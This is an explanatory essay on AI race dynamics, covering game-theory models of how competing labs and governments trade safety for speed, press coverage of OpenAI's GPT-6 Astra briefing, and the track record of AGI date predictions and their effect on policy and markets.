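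Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He argues that two governments that took AGI seriously would both know that falling a few months behind could put them behind permanently, so each would have a strong reason to cheat. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* sets out a bolder thesis, that seeking a decisive advantage is America's best option even if it provokes China into hindering the project or starting its own.

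Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. They think no real rival is certain to do so. Their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest therefore depends on each country being able to influence the other.

### Racing to the precipice

Companies can end up racing even when they would all rather not. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that Hassabis was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but both of their companies kept releasing new models.

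Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how this happens:

1. Several teams, *n* in all, compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
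4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 point if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

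Suppose µ is 2 and enmity is 1. With two teams, *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both take full precautions. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/2, or 0.005. But in the one-in-two case where it would have won anyway, it would now run an extra 0.01 risk of disaster. That is an expected loss of 0.005, which cancels the gain.

With five teams, the same cut still raises a team's chance of winning by 0.005, but the expected loss from lower safety falls to 0.01/5, or 0.002, because each team has only a one-in-five chance of winning. Each team therefore keeps cutting. As safety falls, winning is worth less, and the gain and the loss balance again at *s* = 0.4, where the gain is 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002. The race then ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. If enmity were 0.5, the five teams would choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20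 percent.

Information makes this race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ held at 2 and enmity at 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Then mainly weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

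The finding about information depends heavily on the model's assumption that the highest score always wins, which makes even a tiny lead very valuable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled races in which a small lead may improve the odds of winning without guaranteeing it, and found that public information is generally less risky than private information. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, although those who learn that they are close cut safety drastically.

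Teams in the 2013 model also choose their safety level once, and only the winner's choice matters. Real labs revise their precautions with every new AI system, and can make money in second place. The 2013 model fits them best if they all expect the next system to decide the race permanently.

### The critical number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, examines firms with limited resources. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first but leaves less for safety. If the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though AGI has a negative expected value for each of them.

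Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that firms stay in the race "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out still suffers if a competitor causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 100 points to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and that there is a fixed 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100 points. With two equally matched firms, each expects to gain 40 points from its chance of building safe AGI and lose 20 to the risk, for a net gain of 20. With four firms, each expects to break even, and with eight, each expects to lose 10. But a firm that left the eight-firm race would expect to lose 20, because the other seven would carry on. In the actual model, the danger also grows as firms are added.

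The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the firm's choice in this example. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 points instead of 100, staying would be worth −190 and leaving −200, so staying would still be better by 10. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds something similar in a different model and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the critical number and more dangerous above it. This reversal makes sense if the danger depends on the share of resources that firms spend on safety. A firm's reason to hurry is the difference in value between winning now and letting the race continue. In the example, winning now is worth 60 points after allowing for the risk.

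With two firms, AGI is worth 20 points to each, but because it is years away, a firm might value the continuing race at 10. Extra resources bring AGI closer and might raise this value to 12. Winning now then gains the firm 48 points over continuing the race, instead of 50, so it has slightly less reason to hurry and can devote a larger share of its resources to safety. With eight firms, the continuing race might be worth −5, and bringing AGI closer lowers this to −6. Winning now then gains the firm 66 points instead of 65, so it shifts towards speed. At the critical number of firms, AGI is worth nothing to them on average, so its arrival date doesn't affect how they choose between speed and safety.

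A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Nobody knows whether the industry is above or below the critical number. In the example the number is four, but it would be nine if the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent instead of 20.

The model also implies that a firm can make its rivals slow down by committing to caution, as long as they believe the commitment. Anthropic's old safety policy was never such a commitment, because the company could amend it whenever it liked.

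Real labs have more choices than the model allows. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds customers, who also use a lab's computing power. In its simulations, moving some of that power from customers to safety research reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in a pessimistic case and from 25 to 14 percent in a milder one. Customers would get worse service, but the lab could develop new capabilities just as quickly, so it wouldn't have to fall behind.

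Even the finding that more firms mean more danger depends on the model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses players who push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold that endangers them all. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless.

### When rivals can respond

Labs can watch each other and change speed, which matters more than any of these details. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium.

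Greater danger therefore deters these firms, unlike those in the suicide region. They earn profits throughout, even when they are behind, so a disaster would destroy something they already have, and there is no final prize to justify the gamble. This describes today's labs fairly well, since they have paying customers, but it would fit less well if one of them came to believe that a decisive advantage was within reach.

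Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* adds that if firms are too slow to learn that a rival has decided to stop, they may race until disaster is certain. This supports letting outsiders inspect the labs, as Amodei has proposed. The 2013 model, by contrast, could suggest that ignorance is safer.

### How talk of a race can start one

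The stag hunt also explains how belief in a race could cause one. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will hold back. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, and taking the numbers literally, the country expects 2.5 points from holding back and 2 from racing. If speeches about a race persuade it that the chance is only 30 percent, it expects 1.5 points from holding back and 1.6 from racing, so it races. The rival sees this and races too, and both get 1 point instead of 5. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would not change the outcome, because both countries would race anyway.

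In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of the risks of describing AI development as a race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two ways in which racing can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A rival may start racing in response, which Arbel and Tokson also fear, or may wrongly conclude that mutual restraint was never possible. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no true race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between labs and countries, and many leading models were open to anyone.

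Governments also respond to what their rivals build. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Washington because of its capabilities, and gentler rhetoric from Beijing would not have changed that. Actions meant to make restraint possible can also look like racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing a competitor's AI development as one of a racing country's two priorities, so Beijing could reasonably see the chip controls Amodei wants during a slowdown as part of a race.

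## How news coverage shapes expectations about dates and rivals

Talk of a race can help start one only if people hear it, and most people, including most legislators, hear it from journalists. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, briefed reporters on GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within a day many outlets had written stories based on the same few sentences. These differed on who had claimed that AGI was here, how firmly they had claimed it, and what the term meant.

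### One briefing, many stories

Brockman gave a personal opinion, left readers to make up their own minds and offered no definition of AGI. Information Age prints the fullest version of his answer. In it, he imagined people asking, a couple of years later, when AGI was created, and said, "I think it's going to be about this time". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

The Next Web correctly attributed the claim to Brockman but left out most of his doubt. Its headline was that he "says AGI has arrived", and its first paragraph said he told reporters that Astra qualified, though he had left that question to readers. Axios's headline attributed his closing words to OpenAI, but its article later described the view as his personal belief. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra*, also conflicts with its article, which describes OpenAI as "not quite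 declaring AGI".

Other outlets attributed the claim to OpenAI throughout. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote for VentureBeat that Astra was a model "the company says likely marks the onset" of AGI. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, wrote for Semafor that OpenAI had said the model "meaningfully approximates" it. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* gave a stronger version of OpenAI's claim, that Astra "marks the arrival of AGI". The headline of The American Bazaar's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, calls it a potential step toward AGI* (2026) gave a much weaker one. Someone who read all four would get conflicting accounts of whether OpenAI had reached AGI, come close to it or taken a possible step towards it.

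By September 6 the claim had become more definite. Kagi News (2026), an automatic digest of other outlets' coverage, reported that "OpenAI said" Astra had crossed the AGI threshold.

| Source | Who makes the claim | What the claim is | Definition given with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's own words | Brockman, "personally" | "I do think we're there" | None |
| The Next Web | Brockman | AGI has arrived | "Generally smarter than humans" |
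| Axios | OpenAI in the headline, Brockman in the text | The "AGI era" has begun | None |
| Forlini, for Fortune | Brockman | It is reasonable to call Astra the first AGI | OpenAI's Charter, misremembered |
| Franzen | OpenAI | Astra probably marks the start of AGI | OpenAI's Charter |
| Ruberry | OpenAI | Astra comes meaningfully close to AGI | None |
| Fast Company Middle East | OpenAI | Astra marks the arrival of AGI | OpenAI's Charter |
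| Kagi News | OpenAI | Astra has crossed the AGI threshold | OpenAI's Charter |

The definitions that reporters added changed the claim more than the headlines did. Reporters had good reason to quote the Charter, because readers need to know what AGI means. But readers who see "OpenAI says this is AGI" next to the Charter's definition will conclude that OpenAI says Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman did not say that, and OpenAI published no evidence for it. Forlini noted that the definition is disputed, but gave OpenAI's as a system that does "all economically valuable work as well as or better than humans". The Charter's definition covers "most" such work, not "all", and requires a system to outperform humans, while hers also accepts one that only equals them.

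Android Authority needed only one sentence to report the briefing accurately, writing that OpenAI "isn't officially calling Astra AGI" but that its president personally thinks "we're there".

The outlets that blamed or credited OpenAI for Brockman's remark had some justification. He is the company's president, he was speaking at its briefing, and he presumably knew which line reporters would use. Siegler predicted that day that "Every headline is going to be that quote," and many were, though Fortune and Semafor led on other things. OpenAI gained headlines about having built AGI, while its written announcement made no such claim and Brockman could say he had only given an opinion. According to Information Age, Altman, the chief executive, had said shortly beforehand that declaring AGI would have no significance at all.

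Many of these stories also draw on other outlets' reporting. The Next Web took Brockman's words from the Washington Post, Gizmodo from Wired, Android Authority from TechCrunch and Siegler from The New Stack. A reader who sees the same claim in five places may think each reporter checked it, when they are all repeating what one man said in a single call.

### How a race story comes together

Ruberry opens by reporting that OpenAI has released a model that, by the company's own account, surpasses Anthropic's best and approximates AGI. That sentence contains most of a race story, with two competitors, a leader and a finish line, and the source for all of it is the company in the lead. He could have used the same facts to write a duller sentence with no race in it, saying that OpenAI had released a model that did much better than its last one on several tests and that the company would limit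 who could use it.

Claims about who is ahead are often weaker than they sound. The Next Web ran the headline "OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic", and OpenAI did publish results from many tests on which Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Claude was still ahead on the broadest index in OpenAI's own tables. Forlini reported more cautiously that Astra's scores were better "on a wide range of tasks".

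The lead can also change often without anyone pulling away. Suppose three labs each release a model every three months, with their releases a month apart, and every new model is slightly better than the last. There will be a new leader every month, and so twelve stories a year about one company overtaking another, even though all three labs are improving at the same rate. Something like this has happened since late 2025, when Altman declared his "code red" because reviewers preferred Google's Gemini 3. Axios noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google had all announced updates in the same week as Astra.

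News stories about which AI company is ahead resemble a long-standing kind of election reporting that media scholars call horse-race coverage. Elections have a fixed date and an official vote count, but the race to artificial general intelligence has neither, so reporters rely on test scores and on what executives tell them.

Most of those executives work for the company in the story. Everyone Axios and Forlini quoted on Astra worked for OpenAI. One reason is that news outlets publish quickly. On the day of the briefing, VentureBeat published Franzen's story at 2:00 p.m. Eastern time, International Business Times published *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) at 2:38, and Fortune published its story at 2:44. Few outside researchers had used the model by then, so even a reporter who phoned several would have learned little. Information Age quoted two academics at length, both of whom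 doubted that Astra was AGI, but it published the following week, after most readers had seen the first stories.

The fullest count of sources is in *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen for the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford. It examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures cover one country and predate ChatGPT, so they can't establish how reporters work now, but they show that reporters were already letting companies set the subject before the present race began.

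A story can be accurate even when executives dominate it. They know more about their models than anyone else, and reporters who leave them out will miss things. They also sometimes say things that don't flatter their company. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the same briefing that the company would need to get better at monitoring its models. But company sources have a good reason to describe their work as a contest they are winning, and a psychology professor or labour economist who was asked the same questions might not mention rivals at all.

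### Two books on what drives the contest

Book writers have more time than news reporters to ask why the companies compete. In *Supremacy* (2024), Parmy Olson attributes the race to the cost of the research and the size of the few companies that could pay for it. She follows two founders, Altman and Hassabis, who both began with hopes of building AGI for everyone's benefit but needed enormous computing power to do the research. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, and Altman took Microsoft's money. In Olson's account, both men gradually lost control of their ideals to Google and Microsoft, which were defending their businesses.

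Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) puts much more weight on choices made at OpenAI. The company bet that making models bigger would lead to AGI, and competitors did the same once the bet seemed to work. Hao compares the resulting industry to a colonial empire, which takes other people's resources and justifies this with a civilising mission. The resources she describes include writers' work, water and electricity for data centres, and the labour of poorly paid people who label data. In her account, belief in AGI serves as the civilising mission, and fear of a worse rival empire keeps the companies pushing ahead.

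Olson's and Hao's accounts lead to different remedies. If Olson is right, another idealistic founder would end up in the same position, as Anthropic's founders perhaps have with their own large investors, and only changing who pays for AI would make much difference. Hao's account implies that the industry could have taken another route and still might. OpenAI's early emails support parts of both accounts. Altman and Musk feared Google before they had investors to please, which fits Hao's emphasis on belief, but the need for money changed OpenAI's structure within a few years, as Olson would expect.

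Hao's argument that a different route was available is the harder of the two to test, because no company tried to reach the same abilities with far fewer resources until the large models had shown what was possible. DeepSeek later needed less money than its American competitors, but it was following an approach they had already found. Neither author's argument depends on AGI being near, which is a strength, and neither helps a reader judge whether the companies will reach their goal in 2027 or 2047.

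### The predicted dates

Newspapers have printed dates for AGI from most of the people in this story. The dates are hard to compare because some are forecasts with a probability attached, some are remarks about what "could" happen, and several are based on different meanings of AGI. Goldman collected some of them in August 2025. The table adds others and shows where each stood in early December 2026.

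| Who and when | Prediction | What would count | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2011 | 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028 | Probably his 2008 definition, the mental tasks people can typically do | Not yet due |
| 2,778 AI researchers, late 2023 | 50 percent chance by 2047 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Not yet due |
| Elon Musk, by 2025 | AGI as soon as 2025 or 2026 | No definition reported | Cannot be scored |
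| Sam Altman, late 2024 | AGI might come in 2025 | No definition reported | Cannot be scored |
| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI as early as 2026 | His six properties | Met in part |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI "will emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Much the same properties | Due within months |
| Eric Schmidt, April 2025 | AGI within three to five years | No definition reported | Due 2028 to 2030 |
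| Sam Altman, September 2025 | By 2030, models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do" | Only those words | Arguably met |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | Models might do most or all of a software engineer's work in 6 to 12 months | That work, though not how to measure it | Due by January 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, May 2026 | AGI around 2030, perhaps 2029 | Every mental ability people have | Not yet due; by October he expected it in two or three years |

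A prediction needs a deadline and a test before anyone can judge it right or wrong. Musk's had no test and no real deadline, because "as soon as 2026" gives only the earliest possible date and allows for 2050. Amodei's "as early as 2026" has the same weakness, although he described his target in much more detail. Anthropic's statement of March 2025 is the easiest to check, since it uses the word "will" and its window ends in early 2027. Even so, people will argue about whether a model is better than a Nobel laureate in "most" fields.

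Windows Central quotes Altman saying of AGI on a podcast in December 2025 that "we never defined that", and then proposing that everyone agree AGI had already gone by. A prediction that AGI will arrive in 2025 can't be proved wrong if the person who made it can decide afterwards what the word meant.

In late 2024, an interviewer from Y Combinator, the start-up investor Sam Altman once ran, asked him what he was excited about in 2025. He said AGI, then mentioned the child he was about to have. Reporters treated this answer, which was barely a prediction, as a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2025.

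A probability is more honest than a bare date, but a single one can be hard to judge. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives AGI by 2028 a 90 percent chance will score 0.01 if it arrives by then and 0.81 if it doesn't. Legg's 50 percent will score 0.25 either way, so his forecast can never look foolish, and people can judge it only alongside many others he has made. It still deserves some credit, because in 2011 most researchers would have put the date much later, and he has kept to it for 15 years.

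*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of researchers that Katja Grace and her colleagues ran for the research group AI Impacts, shows how far wording alone can move a date. Grace's team asked some participants when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer gave even odds by 2047. They asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the even-odds date was 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but they are 69 years apart. The first date had also moved 13 years earlier since a similar survey only a year before. Researchers don't have a settled date in mind, and a journalist who quotes "2047" without the question gives readers only half of the result.

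That survey also predates the reasoning models and the results of 2026, so it shows what researchers thought before then. Even at that time, the executives were giving much earlier dates. They may have known more, since they could see unreleased models. But reporters' choices matter too. Suppose ten experts expect AGI in 2027, 2029, 2031 and so on, every two years up to 2045. Their median is 2036. If a reporter quotes the three who gave the earliest dates because they make better stories, the dates readers see will average 2029, even though every quotation is accurate.

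A headline can also make a vague remark sound more definite. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, reports that Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt he would be "very surprised" if models couldn't do things by 2030 that people can't. Taken literally, that is a low bar, because a pocket calculator already does things that people can't. Altman meant something more ambitious and talked about scientific discoveries, but "surpass human intelligence" is Fortune's wording, not his.

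The rest of the headline, "His rival AI billionaires say it'll be even sooner", presents the forecasts as a contest. The article gives a date from only one rival, Amodei, who expected AI to beat people "in almost everything" by 2027. The other rival, Musk, gives no date in his quotation, which is about money becoming irrelevant "at some point in the future".

Fortune first ran a version of the same article in September 2025 and republished it on June 21, 2026. The new version introduces the forecast as possibly Altman's boldest yet and says he visited a Texas data centre "this week", although he made those remarks there the previous September. In the meantime he had twice suggested that AGI had already arrived, though he took the second claim back. A reader in June 2026 would have seen a nine-month-old forecast that was more cautious than anything he had said since. Gizmodo made a similar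 mistake in September 2026, when it reported that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" earlier that year. He had said it in August 2025, so his change of mind looked more sudden than it was.

### GPT-5 and the two surprises

Expectations for GPT-5 rose for eight months before OpenAI released it in August 2025. In December 2024, Windows Central reported on a post by Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who thought the company had already achieved AGI. He argued that its models were "better than most humans at most tasks", though Windows Central noted that he hadn't claimed they were better than people at everything. An employee's opinion on social media had become news about the company, much as Brockman's opinion did 21 months later.

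OpenAI showed its reasoning model o3 two weeks after that. Fortune (2024) reported that some people immediately asked whether this was AGI. According to the article, François Chollet, who created the test on which o3 had done so well, called the model a big milestone but said it still couldn't solve some simple tasks. The article defined AGI as the point when AI performs "at least as well as humans at certain tasks", but the chess computer Deep Blue had already met that definition in 1997. In *Closer than ever*, published on the Israeli site Ynet, Shahaf wrote that the launch was probably the most significant event in the history of AI. He treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, and the summary above his article described Google and Amazon as pushing to compete.

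The next month, rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, describes Altman trying to stop them by complaining about "Twitter hype". Altman had helped to cause the hype by writing earlier that January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

By August, people expected something extraordinary, and Altman encouraged them by comparing GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Goldman said the model "landed with a thud" and described it as small improvements combined with a router, a program that decides which version of the model answers each question. Some of the anger had little to do with the model's intelligence. The router malfunctioned on the first day, so people often got a weaker version than they should have, and OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model whose manner many users liked. It brought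 GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4, scoring more than twice as high on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. But OpenAI had released o1, o3 and other models in between, so users already had most of the improvement when GPT-5 came out. If a lab raises a score from 27 to 57 through six releases of five points each, each release will seem minor, and the sixth will seriously disappoint people who expected it to provide all 30 points.

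Coverage then became more doubtful about rapid progress. Goldman wrote that "the AGI fever is breaking" and linked this to growing concern that progress might be slower than insiders had claimed. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, told her the change was "very healthy" because markets reward companies for what they deliver. She also quoted people who thought the dangers were as serious as ever. Still, one disappointing product was weak evidence that progress was slowing, especially since a faulty router and an unpopular withdrawal had affected this release.

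The inference was wrong. Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to Franzen. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that the jump to Astra from the model before it was larger than the previous jump. In September 2025, Altman told Die Welt that AI might make scientific discoveries beyond people's unaided reach "in another couple of years", and OpenAI had its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem a year later.

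The sceptics of August 2025 were therefore wrong about speed, though those who said only that GPT-5 wasn't AGI have nothing to retract. Ben Goertzel, for example, said that it lacked real understanding, continuous learning and grounded experience, as Goldman reports. His objections about understanding and grounded experience are no easier to check than Musk's date. A sceptic who wants credit for being right should also name a test and a deadline. Chollet came closest, because he had built a test, said what o3 could not yet do, and kept making harder versions as models passed the old ones.

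Anyone who followed only the headlines would have thought AGI was almost here in January 2025, further away in August and already here the following September, although the models improved throughout. Comparing scores on the same test a year apart is a better way to judge how fast AI is advancing than following reactions to each launch.

### What researchers have measured

Critics of race coverage say that it makes the public accept less regulation, since few people want their own side to slow down. This is plausible, but the experimental evidence is limited. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one relevant experiment in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They showed some participants an argument for keeping America's lead over China, others a warning about the dangers of an arms race, and others an appeal to common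 humanity. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers.

The messages changed people's answers very little. Participants who had read about the dangers favoured cooperation over investment, while the other groups supported the two about equally. So a warning about the race may have had a slight effect, while an appeal to win it had no clear effect. But the experiment was about weapons, not laws for companies, and it compared arguments about a race without isolating the effect of the word "race". It also took place before most people had used a chatbot.

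A more direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could write two news stories with the same facts about a new model, mention rivals and a finish line in only one, and ask readers whether the government should be able to block unsafe models. If support were 60 percent after the plain story and 55 percent after the race story, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines about extinction were more than three times that size, so a study this large is feasible. Their result is a reason for caution, because it contradicted what many critics had confidently assumed.

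The US Senate's vote on a moratorium on state AI laws is a rougher test of how much race coverage matters. Senators had heard for years that such laws would hand the lead to China, and almost all of them still voted against the moratorium. Race coverage may have made the fight closer in the House, or encouraged Trump's later order against state laws, but it clearly doesn't always decide the outcome.

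There is better evidence that coverage affects share prices, at least briefly. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, along with a paper explaining how it worked. American markets were open for the next four days, and Nvidia's shares ended the week higher than before the release. Over the weekend, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and the story of a cheap Chinese rival was widely reported. On Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, cutting the company's value by about $590 billion. The model had been public for a week by then, and the change since its release was mainly in how many people were talking about it and what they thought it meant.

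That is only one event, and attention may not fully explain it. Investors needed time to read a technical paper, and the app's popularity was new information about DeepSeek as a competitor. News also doesn't always have this effect. Nvidia's shares slipped only 2 percent after Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Investors seem to have reacted much more strongly to news of a rival that threatened sales than to the claim that AGI had been reached.

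The longer-term claim, that promises of AGI have steered investment away from other kinds of AI, is much harder to test. Nobody can observe how much investors would have spent without the promises, and the models kept improving, which would have attracted money anyway. Information Age quotes Toby Walsh's view that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that Gizmodo put at more than $1 trillion, so Walsh has identified a real incentive to promise AGI, but that isn't evidence that investors believed the promises.

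Executives think their words affect policy. In May 2026 Hassabis told an audience at Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He later told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms partly to make governments and economists prepare more urgently. He also complained that his economist friends were "still not taking this seriously enough". He hoped for a federal order requiring tests before companies released new models. President Trump signed an order the following month, but it left testing voluntary, according to The Next Web.
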